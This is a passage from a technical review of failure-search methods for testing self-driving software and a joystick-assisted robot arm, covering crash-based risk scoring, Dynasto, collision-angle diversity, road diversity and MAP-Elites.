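The best evidence on real crashes favours learning from what actually happened. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, trained a risk score on recorded crashes and near-crashes of ordinary drivers. Nobody can say exactly how dangerous each moment was, but it is often clear which of two moments was worse. A moment just before a crash is usually more dangerous than one several seconds earlier, and both are usually more dangerous than an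 uneventful drive. If two moments have scores $R_1$ and $R_2$, the model gives the probability that the first is more dangerous as

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

With scores of 3 and 1, this is about 88%. Training adjusts the scores to agree with as many of the known comparisons as possible.

On two large sets of recorded driving, the learned score gave earlier and more precise collision warnings than existing physical measures. Li and colleagues tested it only as a warning system for human driving, so it may not work as well for guiding a search towards failures of driving software. Their method can also use the crash records to adjust and combine existing formulas, so testers could benefit from it while keeping measures such as time to collision.

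## Separating valid and different failures in recent driving tests

A successful search can record hundreds of collisions, many of them unavoidable or nearly identical. Recent studies therefore discard the collisions that reveal little about the tested car and group the rest.

Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues (2026), in *Dynasto*, describe a process that does both. They test a car against one other vehicle, the adversary, on a two-lane highway in HighwayEnv, a simple two-dimensional simulator.

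### Searching the moves, then the starting positions

A scenario has dynamic parts, such as when the adversary brakes, and static parts, such as where both cars start. Dynasto searches the dynamic parts first. A reinforcement learner controls the adversary for up to 40 steps. At each step, it can change lanes left or right, speed up, slow down or carry on. Both cars start at 25 metres per second, with the adversary 32 to 80 metres ahead. When the learner causes a valid collision, the program records the adversary's moves.

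A genetic algorithm then searches the static parts. It keeps a population of 100 candidate scenarios and repeatedly combines and slightly alters the best ones. Each candidate consists of 11 numbers: the position, speed, heading, lane and target lane of each car, and an index identifying one of the recorded failures. The simulator replays the adversary's moves from that recording while the tested car reacts freely. The same braking manoeuvre may cause different crashes from different starting positions.

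### Which collisions count

Dynasto's validity check asks whether the adversary left the tested car enough room. If the following car drives at $v_f$ and the leading car at $v_l$, the safe distance in metres is

$$d = \frac{v_f^2 - v_l^2}{2 \times 5} + 0.2\,v_f + 5.$$

This assumes that both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared and that the tested car responds within 0.2 seconds. The last term is a margin of 5 metres. The safe distance is 10 metres if both cars drive at 25 metres per second, and 32.5 metres if the leading car drives at only 20.

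A collision is invalid if the adversary cut in or braked in front of the tested car from less than the safe distance, or accelerated behind it in the same lane. A collision is also invalid if the adversary swerved into a car alongside. Every other collision is valid and earns the learner 30 points. For an invalid collision, the learner loses a fifth of a point for each metre by which the adversary was too close. The learner also earns a small reward at each step for being within the safe distance, which guides it towards a collision.

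The rules allow the adversary to cut in 10 metres ahead of the tested car, which covers that distance in 0.4 seconds at 25 metres per second. Most drivers would call such a cut-in reckless. With a response time of one second, the same formula gives 30 metres, so the choice of settings can determine which car is blamed, as with RSS.

The rules can also discard real failures, because they apply to the whole run up to the collision. Suppose the adversary cuts in too closely, the tested car recovers, and 20 steps later the tested car steers into the adversary for no reason. The rules still classify the collision as invalid because of the early cut-in. Humeniuk and colleagues checked the rules against 50 hand-labelled scenarios, but this check covers only the kinds of cases included in those 50.

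*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) instead checks whether a competent reference driver would have avoided the collision. If the reference driver also crashes, the collision is weak evidence against the tested car. This check would keep a collision after a cut-in at 8 metres if a competent driver could still have braked in time, whereas Dynasto would discard it. But the study's main reference driver can only speed up or slow down, so the check may discount collisions that the tested car could have avoided by steering.

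Both checks cover only collisions. *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) points out that a car can also drive carelessly without colliding, and gives an example with a range of starting positions from which no collision occurs however carelessly the car drives. A test that counts collisions would pass the car in all of them. The paper also criticises most methods of this kind for ignoring what a car is entitled to assume, for instance that drivers on side roads will obey their stop signs when the car is on a priority road.

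Some simulators need a further check because they use a neural network to generate the simulated world as the test runs. *WM-Cov* (2026) separates valid failures from duplicates, invalid scenarios, simulator artefacts, and runs in which the simulator did not produce the conditions the tester asked for. Engineers can't learn anything about the driving software from a crash caused by an artefact, such as a car that appears out of nowhere.

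### Two cut-ins, one failure

Dynasto removes duplicates by comparing the last eight steps before each collision. It describes each step by three numbers for the relative position and speed of the two cars, which gives a list of 24 numbers per failure. If the distance between two lists is below a threshold, it keeps only one of the failures. Humeniuk and colleagues set the threshold using about 100 scenarios they had sorted by hand into similar and distinct.

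This removes near-copies, but it can treat failures as different when an engineer would call them the same. Suppose that in run A, the tested car and the adversary both drive at 25 metres per second. The adversary cuts in 12 metres ahead, waits and brakes, and the tested car drives into it. In run B, the same thing happens at 21 metres per second, with the adversary cutting in 24 metres ahead. In both runs, the tested car fails to brake for a car that has just moved in front of it, but the program may keep both because the positions and speeds differ.

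To group such runs, Dynasto replaces the measurements at each step with a code for what happens. For example, 6 means that the adversary cuts in, 7 that it brakes ahead in the same lane, 1 that the tested car changes lane into the adversary beside it, 999 that a collision occurs, and 0 that nothing notable happens. Dynasto measures the difference between two runs by their Levenshtein distance, which is the fewest codes one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other.

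| Run | What happens | Codes | Changes needed to match A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Adversary cuts in 12 m ahead and brakes | 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 999 | 0 |
| B | Adversary cuts in 24 m ahead and brakes one step longer | 0 0 0 6 0 0 7 7 7 999 | 1 |
| C | Tested car steers into the adversary beside it | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 999 | 3 |
| D | Like A, but the adversary waits five steps longer before braking | 0 0 0 6 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 7 7 999 | 5 |

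A and B are now close together and C is further away, as they should be. But D is further from A than C is, although D shows the same failure as A, because every uneventful step adds a zero. Removing repeated zeros would fix this.

Dynasto's next stage partly corrects for this. It links each run to its nearest neighbours, with stronger links between more similar runs, and the Leiden algorithm then looks for groups with many links inside them and few to other runs. If the collection also contains runs with one, two or three extra steps of waiting, they can form a chain that connects A to D. Humeniuk and colleagues chose the number of neighbours so that the result matched the seven groups into which they had sorted about 100 scenarios.

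Even a perfect grouping of events would not explain why a failure happened. A car may fail to brake because it did not detect the vehicle ahead or because it detected it but planned badly, and the codes would be the same. *Bug2Scenario* (2026) starts from one known failure and evidence of its cause, such as software logs, and generates variations of the scenario. A new failure counts as the same one only if the recorded evidence also fits the original cause. *Causality-aware Safety Testing for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) uses causes to measure variety, since a vehicle that plays no part in a crash can make two scenarios look different. Its search found 134% more varied violations on average than the best rival method, but the comparison was between whole methods, so it doesn't show how much the causal measure contributed.

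### What Dynasto found

Humeniuk and colleagues tested two small neural networks that had learned to drive in the same simulator. They allowed each method up to 4,000 test runs and repeated each experiment at least ten times. Dynasto sorted about 200 unique failures per network into about 12 groups. In the recordings they watched from these groups, the tested car mostly changed lanes without enough room or failed to brake for a slower car ahead. These are real weaknesses, although the networks had trained for only 8,000 steps and were probably easy to make fail.

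One comparison comes close to varying only the metric. An earlier method by Doreste and colleagues also used deep Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, but rewarded every collision equally. The learner with the validity reward found more valid failures, but the study used the same rule to reward that learner and to count its successes. Using a reference driver to check a sample of each method's collisions would have been a more independent test.

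The other comparisons keep the validity rule and change the search. Adding the search over starting positions produced roughly 60% to 70% more valid failures than the learner found alone. Humeniuk and colleagues also replaced the genetic algorithm with random starting positions. The genetic algorithm found 31% more failures than random choice for one of the two drivers, but it did not find significantly more groups of failures for either, so most of its extra failures were probably more examples of the same kinds. A tester who only counted failures would have missed this.

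### Comparing collisions at the moment of impact

Dynasto sorts failures after the search, so it cannot steer the search towards kinds of failure it has not yet found. *Diverse Safety-Critical Scenario Generation for Automated Vehicles* (Javanmardi, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) makes variety part of the search. Corso and colleagues had already done this in the crosswalk scenario by comparing whole paths, but Javanmardi and colleagues compare only the most dangerous moment of each run.

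In their first test, two cars approach an intersection from opposite directions along fixed paths and take the same exit. The search chooses three numbers: the time at which each car enters, between 0 and 10 seconds, and the speed of the other car, between 0 and 30 metres per second. If $\eta$ stands for these three numbers, the criticality of the scenario is

$$C(\eta) = \begin{cases} \tfrac{1}{2} v_{\text{col}} & \text{if the cars collide} \\ -d_{\min} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

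where $v_{\text{col}}$ is their relative speed at impact and $d_{\min}$ the smallest distance between them. A miss by 3 metres scores −3, and a collision at a relative speed of 10 metres per second scores 5. The optimisation problem is to find values of $\eta$ that maximise $C$ within the allowed ranges. Local maxima count too, because a less severe collision may be of a different kind.

To tell kinds apart, Javanmardi and colleagues use two angles at the most dangerous moment. One is the difference $\theta$ between the directions in which the cars are heading, and the other is the direction $\phi$ of the other car as seen from the tested one. The dissimilarity of two scenarios is

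$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(\Delta\phi)^2}$$

with the angles in radians. Two side impacts whose headings differ by 10 degrees have a dissimilarity of 0.12 if $\phi$ is the same. A side impact at a right angle and a collision between cars heading the same way have a dissimilarity of at least 1.11.

The search is a genetic algorithm that preserves unusual scenarios. In each generation, it goes through the scenarios from most to least critical and makes a scenario the "seed" of a new group if its dissimilarity from every existing seed is more than 0.3. Seeds survive into the next generation even when other scenarios are more critical.

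The baseline was the same algorithm with a different dissimilarity metric, which compared the three search parameters instead of the angles. The group threshold also had to change to suit the new scale. This is therefore a test of the metric itself. In the run that Javanmardi and colleagues chose as representative, the results were:

| Place | Angles: scenarios returned | Angles: distinct kinds | Parameters: scenarios returned | Parameters: distinct kinds |
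|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intersection | 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 |
| Roundabout | 3 | 3 | 9 | 2 |

Average variety over ten runs was also higher in both places when the search used the angles. But the same two angles guided that search and measured its variety, so the pictures of the collisions are better evidence. They show that in one run at the intersection, the search with angles found rear-end collisions and the search with parameters found none.

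The parameters were also a poor choice for a baseline. If both cars enter four seconds later, the same collision simply happens four seconds later. With each parameter scaled to run from 0 to 1, each entry time changes by 0.4, and the parameter dissimilarity is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.4^2 + 0.4^2 + 0^2}{3}} \approx 0.33.$$

This exceeds the baseline's limit of 0.25, so the search would count one collision as two kinds. Using the interval between the two entry times, instead of the times themselves, would have avoided the error and might have reduced the advantage of the angles.

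The experiment also included no driving software. The tested car follows its path at 5 metres per second whatever the other car does, so the collisions show which impacts are possible on those paths but don't reveal the mistakes a driving system makes.

### What crash records add

All of these searches choose values for quantities that someone has already put into the simulator. Crash records can show what is missing from it. In *Scenario Generation for Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems Using Real-World Failure Records*, Parashar and Fan (2026) started from 2,295 crashes of automated vehicles reported to NHTSA, the American road safety regulator. Removing records with redacted descriptions left 1,911. Of these, they kept only the 235 crashes in which both vehicles were going straight or turning, because their simulator could reproduce those easily.

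They sorted the 235 crashes into 20 groups by road type, the movements of both vehicles, whether there was a work zone, and the written description. For each group, the language model GPT-5.2 wrote a crash description and turned it into a scenario for the MetaDrive simulator. If the scenario did not cause a collision, the model was given the smallest gap between the cars and adjusted the scenario's numbers once. This reduced the gap in 14 of 16 cases.

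The other four scenarios counted as collisions before any adjustment, and all four had traffic cones on the road. The tested car used the Intelligent Driver Model, as the crosswalk car did, and Parashar and Fan observed that it reacted less to cones than to vehicles. A search over only speeds and gaps would not have found this, because it would never have added cones to the road. Sorting the records first also helped, because it produced three work-zone groups. Only 9 of the 235 crashes happened in work zones, so 20 records picked at random would contain fewer than one such crash on average. The language model added cones to the fourth scenario by mistake.

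The scenarios are only loosely based on the real crashes, however. Parashar and Fan counted 17 of the 20 scenarios as matching their group in road type, movements and work zone. But in five of the 20 descriptions the language model wrote, a vehicle makes a different manoeuvre from the one in its group. When a group's records contained no useful detail, the model made up a plausible crash. Its instructions also ruled out head-on collisions and crashes in which another vehicle hits the tested car from behind. The study had no baseline and varied neither a metric nor the method, so it gives an example of what records can add but doesn't measure how much they help.

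### Whether different roads produce different driving

Many testers assume that varied tests make a car behave in varied ways. In *Does Road Diversity Really Matter in Testing Automated Driving Systems?*, Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2022) noted that nobody had tested this assumption for road shapes, although testers had been using many measures of road diversity for years. Klikovits and colleagues published their analysis plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick a favourable measure after seeing the results.

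A good measure of test diversity should ignore differences that don't affect how the car drives. Rotating a whole road by a few degrees on the map leaves its bends unchanged, so adding the rotated copy to a set of tests should hardly raise the set's diversity. Adding a version with one long, gentle bend in place of the sharp turns should raise it, even if the average curvature is similar.

Klikovits and colleagues planned to draw random sets of 10 to 100 roads from a collection of 97,000 and compare the diversity of the roads in each set with the diversity of the driving. They chose to describe the driving by the average, minimum, maximum and spread of speed, acceleration, braking, steering and position in the lane. The recordings came from two drivers, one that is given the exact shape of the road in advance and a neural network that steers from camera images.

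Klikovits, Riccio and colleagues (2026) published the results under the same title. They compared 53 measures and found a strong correlation between road diversity and behavioural diversity. The best measure, which sorts roads into a grid by their features, reached a correlation of 0.95 and took very little time to compute. This study varies the metric most thoroughly of all these studies, and it does not compare search methods, so differences between them cannot affect the result.

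Some of the correlation could come from set size, which the 2022 plan lists as a possible confounder, since a larger set tends to have both more kinds of road and more kinds of driving. The study also measured behaviour rather than failures. A car can steer and brake in many different ways without leaving its lane, so the result supports using varied roads to exercise the car but does not show that they expose more defects.

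It may not carry over to traffic, either. On an empty road, the shape of the road largely determines how the car has to steer. With several vehicles, very different inputs can lead to the same crash, as the two entry times at the intersection did. *Teach-to-Crash* (2026), which uses language models to write collision scenarios, reports a similar pattern for a rival method, ChatScene. ChatScene's proposed scenarios differed a lot from one another but led to relatively few kinds of collision. It produced 0.64 distinct kinds of collision per scenario run, compared with 0.90 for *Teach-to-Crash*. This comparison is between whole methods, and the ratio also depends on how finely one divides collisions into kinds.

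Testers who have recordings of a car's driving can compare its behaviour directly. *Coverage-Guided Road Selection and Prioritization for Efficient Testing in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) does this when engineers retest a system, and drops roads that produce equivalent driving even if their shapes differ. Road shape is more useful before the first run, when there is no behaviour to compare.

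## A joystick-controlled robot arm: the search and its measures

Tests of driving software vary the traffic around a car, but in shared autonomy the search also has to vary how the person steers. In *A Quality Diversity Approach to Automatically Generating Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios*, Fontaine and Nikolaidis (2020) varied the steering of a person using a joystick to reach a bottle with a robot arm's help. They wanted to know how erratically the person can steer, and how close together two bottles can stand, before the arm fails to reach the right one.

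The single worst scenario is easy to find and unlikely to happen, for instance a person who always pushes the joystick the wrong way. Finding it would not have answered the researchers' question, so they used quality diversity search to look for many different failures.

### The controller

The system under test is a controller called hindsight optimisation, which Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell introduced in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (2015). *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (Javdani, Admoni and colleagues, 2017) explains it in full. Most earlier controllers began to help only once they had identified the person's goal with high confidence, which can take a long time when several objects stand close together. In an experiment where people steered a fork towards one of three bites of food, one such controller took 29.4 seconds on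 average to reach that confidence, and it helped for only 31% of the time. Hindsight optimisation helps from the start, because some movements are useful whichever object the person wants.

The controller keeps a probability for each object and updates it from the joystick. Let $V_g(x)$ be the lowest possible cost of reaching object $g$ when the robot's hand is at $x$. Let $Q_g(x,u)$ be the cost if the person first gives the command $u$ and everything afterwards goes as well as possible. The controller assumes that a person who wants $g$ gives the command $u$ with probability

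$$p(u \mid x, g) = e^{V_g(x) - Q_g(x,u)}.$$

The exponent is zero for a perfect command and becomes more negative as the command adds more unnecessary cost. Suppose two bottles are equally likely at first, and a push adds no unnecessary cost if the person wants bottle A but adds 0.5 units if the person wants bottle B. The likelihoods are 1 and $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.61$, so by Bayes' rule the probability of A rises from 50% to $1/1.61$, or 62%. Ten such pushes raise it to 99%. The controller runs 50 times a second, so this could take a fifth of a second.

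Only the person's commands count as evidence. If the arm's own movements counted too, any help towards A would make A look more likely, which would bring more help towards A.

The controller then has to choose a movement $a$ for the arm. If the goal were known, the best movement would be the one with the lowest cost $Q_g(x,u,a)$. With an unknown goal, the problem is a partially observable Markov decision process, which is a Markov decision process where part of the state is hidden. An exact solution would have to account for everything the controller might learn later, and nobody can compute that for an arm that moves continuously. Hindsight optimisation instead assumes that the goal will become known at the next step. The expected cost is then a simple weighted average,

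$$\sum_g p(g)\, Q_g(x,u,a),$$

and the controller moves the arm in the direction that reduces it fastest. It adds this movement to the person's own command.

For example, suppose both bottles are far away, with A 20 degrees to the left of straight ahead and B 20 degrees to the right, and their probabilities are 70% and 30%. The two pulls add up to 94% of full assistance straight ahead and 14% to the left, so the arm makes good progress although the controller is far from certain. However, the controller never moves the arm just to find out what the person wants. Javdani and colleagues accept this because a person who keeps steering supplies the information anyway.

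They compared the controller with one of the earlier kind by asking ten people to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. People were faster with hindsight optimisation and used the joystick less, but they felt less in control. Studies of this size are still typical. In *Shared Control/Autonomy*, Hagenow, Selvaggio and colleagues reviewed 195 papers published between 2020 and 2024. Among those with a formal user study, the median number of participants was 10.

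Fontaine and Nikolaidis picked this controller because many researchers use it and it had worked well in their own experience. It also links guessing the goal and moving the arm so closely that testing each part alone would not show how the whole system behaves.

### A person made of five waypoints

In the simulation, two bottles stand on a table in front of the arm, anywhere within a 25 by 20 centimetre area. One of them is the goal. The simulated human's ideal path is a straight line from the hand's starting position to that bottle. The program places five evenly spaced waypoints along the line and shifts each one sideways by up to 5 centimetres. The simulated human always pushes the joystick towards the next waypoint, and pushes harder the further away it is. This rule imitates real users in pilot studies, who pushed hard to correct the arm's path and then eased off.

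A scenario therefore consists of nine numbers: two coordinates for each bottle and five sideways shifts. The same nine numbers are meant to produce the same run every time, so one run per scenario is enough.

A run ends when the hand reaches the right bottle or when 10 seconds have passed. The score is the time taken in seconds, and a score of 10 is a failure. The score also guides the search, which favors a run of 8 seconds over one of 5. All failures get the same score, whether the hand would have arrived after 10.5 seconds or was permanently stuck at the wrong bottle.

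### Three diversity measures

Quality diversity search stores its results in an archive, a grid whose axes are diversity measures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis defined three measures and used two at a time.

Distance between goals is the distance from the bottle the person wants, at $g_H$, to the nearest other bottle, at $g_N$:

$$\lVert g_H - g_N \rVert.$$

The distance between the two bottles ranges from 0 to 0.32 metres, the diagonal of the area, and the researchers divided this range into 25 intervals. They expected more failures when the bottles were close together, because pushing the joystick towards one would then also nearly be pushing it towards the other.

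Human variation combines the five sideways shifts $d_1$ to $d_5$ into one number:

$$\sqrt{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2 + d_4^2 + d_5^2}.$$

A straight path has a variation of 0. Shifts of 2, −1, 3, 0 and −2 centimetres give a variation of $\sqrt{18}$, or about 4.2 centimetres. With all five shifts at their limit, the variation is about 11 centimetres. This axis has 100 intervals.

The formula ignores the direction and order of the shifts. The variation is 6.7 centimetres whether all five waypoints are 3 centimetres off towards the wrong bottle or 3 centimetres off on alternating sides of the correct line. The person is much more likely to mislead the controller in the first case, but both scenarios fall in the same column of the grid.

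Human rationality describes the steering by how well it fits a model of a person who tries to reach the goal efficiently. With the hand at $x$, such a person gives the command $u$ with a probability proportional to

$$e^{-\beta\left(\lVert u \rVert + \lVert x + u - g_H \rVert\right)}.$$

The bracket adds the size of the push to the distance that remains after it, and $\beta$ is the rationality coefficient. (The printed exponent has the opposite sign, which would make the most rational people steer away from the bottle, but the text makes clear what the formula should do.)

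Suppose the hand is 20 centimetres from the bottle. After a 1-centimetre push straight towards the bottle, the bracketed term is $1 + 19 = 20$ centimetres. After a 1-centimetre push sideways, it is about 21 centimetres. If $\beta$ is 0, both pushes are equally likely. If $\beta$ is 100, the straight push is 2.8 times as likely as the sideways one, and if $\beta$ is 1,000, it is about 28,000 times as likely.

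The program estimates $\beta$ from the steering of the simulated human, who does not use this model to steer. The program updates the probabilities of a range of values at the start and at each waypoint, then takes the most likely value at the end. The $\beta$ axis runs from 0 to 1,000 in 101 intervals. The upper limit is arbitrary, because the larger $\beta$ is, the better it fits perfect steering, and many of the stored scenarios were at 1,000.

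### Three ways to search

The main search algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe as a way to map what is possible instead of finding one optimum. Their example is a search for the fastest robot of every height and weight. For the arm, the algorithm looks for the slowest run at every combination of, say, distance and variation:

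1. It generates 100 random scenarios, simulates each one, and uses the two measures to assign it to a cell. If several fall in the same cell, it keeps the slowest.
2. It picks a filled cell at random and makes a slightly altered copy of the scenario there. Bottle coordinates change by about 1 centimetre and sideways shifts by about half a centimetre.
3. It simulates the copy, computes its measures and finds its cell.
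4. It stores the copy if that cell is empty or holds a faster run. Otherwise it discards the copy.

Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the algorithm has simulated 10,000 scenarios. Suppose the archive holds a scenario with a distance of 0.100 metres, a variation of 0.0300 and a time of 6 seconds, and the algorithm makes three copies of it:

| Copy | Distance | Variation | Time | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
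| 1 | 0.101 m | 0.0302 m | 7.1 s | same cell, slower: replaces the original |
| 2 | 0.099 m | 0.0305 m | 5.8 s | same cell, faster: discarded |
| 3 | 0.104 m | 0.0305 m | 5.2 s | next cell, which was empty: stored |

Copy 3 stays even though it is the least severe of the three, because scenarios compete only within their own cell. It may later lead to a severe failure in a part of the grid that the search has not reached. Go-Explore uses its pool of cells in a similar way.

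Random search, the first baseline, draws all nine numbers uniformly from their ranges every time.

The second baseline is CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), a widely used optimiser, which here maximises only the time. It draws a batch of scenarios, initially 12, from a bell-shaped distribution over the nine numbers, ranks them by time, and moves the centre of the distribution towards the slowest runs. *Maximum Likelihood-based Online Adaptation of Hyper-parameters in CMA-ES* (2014) explains that this centre is the algorithm's current estimate of the optimum. CMA-ES also changes the distribution's width and stretches it in directions that have led to improvements. For example, if the slowest runs all have bottles close together and waypoints shifted to the left, the next batch will contain more scenarios like that. Fontaine and Nikolaidis used a version that occasionally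 restarts and doubles the batch size each time, which makes it explore more widely.

### What each search found

They ran each method five times on each of three grids, with 10,000 simulated scenarios per run. The third grid has three bottles instead of two. Coverage is the share of cells filled, and the QD-score is the sum of the times in all filled cells. The last column of the table shows the QD-score divided by the number of filled cells.

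| Grid | Method | Coverage | QD-score | Average time per filled cell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance and rationality, two bottles | Random search | 22.3% | 3,464 | 6.2 s |
| | CMA-ES | 24.8% | 4,540 | 7.3 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 62.8% | 10,128 | 6.4 s |
| Distance and variation, two bottles | Random search | 48.4% | 7,782 | 6.4 s |
| | CMA-ES | 38.9% | 7,422 | 7.6 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 63.0% | 11,216 | 7.1 s |
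| Distance and variation, three bottles | Random search | 41.9% | 7,586 | 7.2 s |
| | CMA-ES | 34.5% | 7,265 | 8.4 s |
| | MAP-Elites | 57.4% | 11,204 | 7.8 s |

MAP-Elites had the highest coverage and QD-score on every grid, by margins far larger than chance would explain. Most of its lead in QD-score came from filling more cells. CMA-ES had the highest average time per filled cell on all three grids, as expected, since it concentrates on slow runs. But these averages are not strictly comparable, because each method filled different cells and long times are easier to reach in some cells than in others.

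Neither score measures the number of failures, so the table does not show which method found the most. A run in which the arm reaches the right bottle in 5 seconds fills an empty cell, as a timeout does, and adds 5 to the QD-score. The archives that Fontaine and Nikolaidis print show many timeouts for MAP-Elites but give no totals.

Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty because the search failed to reach it or because no scenario belongs there. Coverage of 63% therefore does not necessarily mean that the search could have filled the other 37% of cells.

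### Why random sampling misses near-perfect users

Random search did worst on the grid that had rationality as an axis. Even one waypoint off the line makes low values of $\beta$ more likely, so most random scenarios end up at the low end of that axis. The measure of human variation has a similar problem.

Random search draws each sideways shift uniformly between −0.05 and 0.05 metres, so the average of $d_i^2$ is $0.05^2/3$. For five shifts together, the typical variation is

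$$\sqrt{5 \times \frac{0.05^2}{3}} \approx 0.065 \text{ metres}.$$

The plain average is slightly lower, at 0.063, and the standard deviation is 0.013, so most random scenarios fall near the middle of an axis that runs from 0 to 0.11.

A near-perfect user needs all five shifts to be close to zero at once. One can picture the five shifts as a point in a five-dimensional cube with sides of 0.1 metres. The variation is the distance of that point from the centre, so it is below 0.01 metres only if the point lies inside a small ball around the centre. The probability is the volume of the ball divided by that of the cube:

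$$\frac{8\pi^2}{15} \times \frac{0.01^5}{0.1^5} \approx 0.000053,$$

which is about one in 19,000. A run of 10,000 random scenarios has a 59% chance of containing no such user at all, although these users take up about 9% of the grid.

Random scenarios also rarely reach the other edges of the grid. About four in 10,000 have a variation above 0.1 metres, because that requires all five shifts to be large. The bottles are more than 25 centimetres apart, the top fifth of the distance axis, in slightly less than 1% of scenarios. *Covariance Matrix Adaptation for the Rapid Illumination of Behavior Space* (2019), an earlier paper by the same two researchers and others, reports the same bunching in a test problem where a few measures summarise many random numbers.

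MAP-Elites can reach the edges in small steps. Suppose it has stored a scenario with a variation of 0.02 metres, which random sampling produces about once in 600 attempts. With the size of change used in the experiment, about 30% of the altered copies have a smaller variation than the original, and about one in 300 has a variation below 0.01 metres. MAP-Elites keeps any copy that falls in an empty cell of the archive and can then alter that copy in turn.

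Failures with near-perfect users matter because they can't be blamed on bad steering, much like the crosswalk collisions in which the car was at fault. CMA-ES doesn't search for these failures, since erratic steering slows the arm more easily. MAP-Elites does so only because the tester made variation an axis of the grid.

### Filling the grid without a search

For two of the three grids, however, a tester could reach the edges more simply, because distance and variation follow directly from the numbers that define a scenario. The tester can therefore calculate the cell before running the simulation. To fill the cell for a distance of 10 centimetres and a variation of half a centimetre, the tester would place the bottles 10 centimetres apart, draw five random shifts and shrink them all by the same factor until the variation is right. With 10,000 runs, each of the 2,500 cells would get four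 attempts.

Mouret and Clune, who introduced MAP-Elites, note that it is unnecessary if one can move directly from one cell to the next, because one can simply go through all the cells. Fontaine and Nikolaidis did not include a baseline that does this. It would probably have beaten MAP-Elites on coverage, but the runs it found within each cell might not have been as slow, because it would not build on the slow scenarios it had already found.

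The rationality estimate, by contrast, depends on where the robot's hand is at each waypoint, which depends on how the controller reacts. A scenario's cell is therefore unknown until the simulation runs, so the search has to discover which scenarios fill which cells. MAP-Elites had its largest advantage over random search on this grid, with almost three times the coverage.

### Later versions of the search

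MAP-Elites alters its scenarios in random directions, which wastes runs when most directions lead to cells that already hold timeouts. Nikolaidis describes two later methods that combine the MAP-Elites grid with CMA-ES. The first, CMA-ME, ranks new scenarios by how much they improve the archive. The improvement is the new time minus the time stored in the scenario's cell, or the new time itself if the cell is empty. CMA-ES then moves its distribution towards the scenarios with the largest improvements.

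This causes a problem when failures all have the same score. The first timeout in an empty cell is an improvement of 10, but a second timeout in the same cell is an improvement of 0, so the search quickly leaves a region full of failures. Once all the nearby cells hold timeouts, the search has nothing to guide its next move.

The second method, CMA-MAE, compares each new time $f$ with a threshold $t$ for the cell instead of with the stored time. The threshold rises gradually:

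$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t + \alpha f.$$

With $\alpha = 0.1$ and a threshold that starts at 0, successive timeouts in one cell count as improvements of 10, 9, 8.1 and so on. The search therefore stays longer in a region with severe failures. Even when every run is a timeout, the search still favors cells it has seldom visited, because their lower thresholds make the improvements larger.

Nikolaidis used CMA-MAE with this value of $\alpha$ in a later search on the same kind of joystick task. That search also used a surrogate model, a neural network that predicts a simulation's outcome. *Surrogate Assisted Generation of Human-Robot Interaction Scenarios* (Bhatt, Nemlekar and colleagues, 2023) introduced this surrogate model to avoid running most of the simulations.

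### Whether the measures themselves helped

The comparison of the three methods in the table depends on the grids chosen for it. Random search and CMA-ES did not use the diversity measures. Fontaine and Nikolaidis sorted the scenarios from those two methods into the same grid afterwards and scored each method by how well its scenarios filled the grid. MAP-Elites was the only method built to fill that grid, so it had a large advantage. The result is still useful to a tester who wants variety in distance and steering, because it shows that MAP-Elites provides more of it than the other two. But it only compares search algorithms and does not test whether distance, variation or rationality were good choices of measure.

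Comparing the three grids with one another does not test this either. Filling 63% of a grid that measures rationality is not equivalent to filling 63% of one that measures variation, because the cells stand for different things, and the third grid also changes the task by adding a bottle. A proper test would run MAP-Elites on several sets of measures, with the same number of simulations for each. One set could include a measure with no obvious connection to the task, such as the left-right position of one bottle. Someone who did not know which set had produced which failures would then sort the failures by cause and count the causes. The study on collision angles at intersections came closer to such a test, because it changed only the metric.

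The measures do provide an archive that an engineer can read like a map. In the later search by Nikolaidis, no run timed out once the bottles were more than a certain distance apart, however erratic the steering. This suggests a practical answer to one of the original questions. A list of the slowest runs from CMA-ES would not show such a boundary. Below that distance, some runs timed out even with nearly perfect steering. In the original experiment, one such failure depended on how the bottles were lined up, which none of the three measures records.

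## Why the arm stopped at the wrong object

A timeout in the archive shows that the arm failed but not why, and some timeouts could have come from simulator quirks. Fontaine and Nikolaidis therefore replayed stored scenarios from different parts of the MAP-Elites archives and watched what the arm did.

When the bottles stood far apart and the simulated human steered almost perfectly, the arm finished quickly. The failures with erratic steering were also expected. The waypoints led the hand towards the wrong bottle, so the controller inferred that this bottle was the human's goal and moved the arm there. In a replay of one such scenario with a perfectly straight path, the arm reached the right bottle.

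But some runs timed out even though the steering was nearly perfect. In one, the bottles stood one closely behind the other as seen from the arm, and the simulated human wanted the far one. The hand moved towards it but stopped when it reached the near bottle. The simulated human kept steering towards the far bottle until time ran out.

Fontaine and Nikolaidis examined the controller's published code and found two causes that together stop the arm at the wrong object. When the hand is close to an object, the controller overestimates the probability that the person wants that object, and the simulated human then pushes too weakly to move the hand away.

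### A cost that falls near every object

The controller infers the person's goal by asking how much unnecessary cost each command would add if the person wanted a given object. Javdani and colleagues chose a simple cost. At every time step, a hand at distance $d$ from the object costs

$$C = \begin{cases} \alpha & \text{if } d > \delta \\ \alpha\, d/\delta & \text{if } d \le \delta \end{cases}$$

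so the cost is constant far away and falls in a straight line to zero within a distance $\delta$ of the object. They based this on how people steer, which is fast at first and then slowly as they line the hand up for the grasp. Someone who slows down next to an object usually does want it, and the falling cost lets the controller pick this up and help with the last few centimetres. They called the formula a baseline and said it was by no means the best choice.

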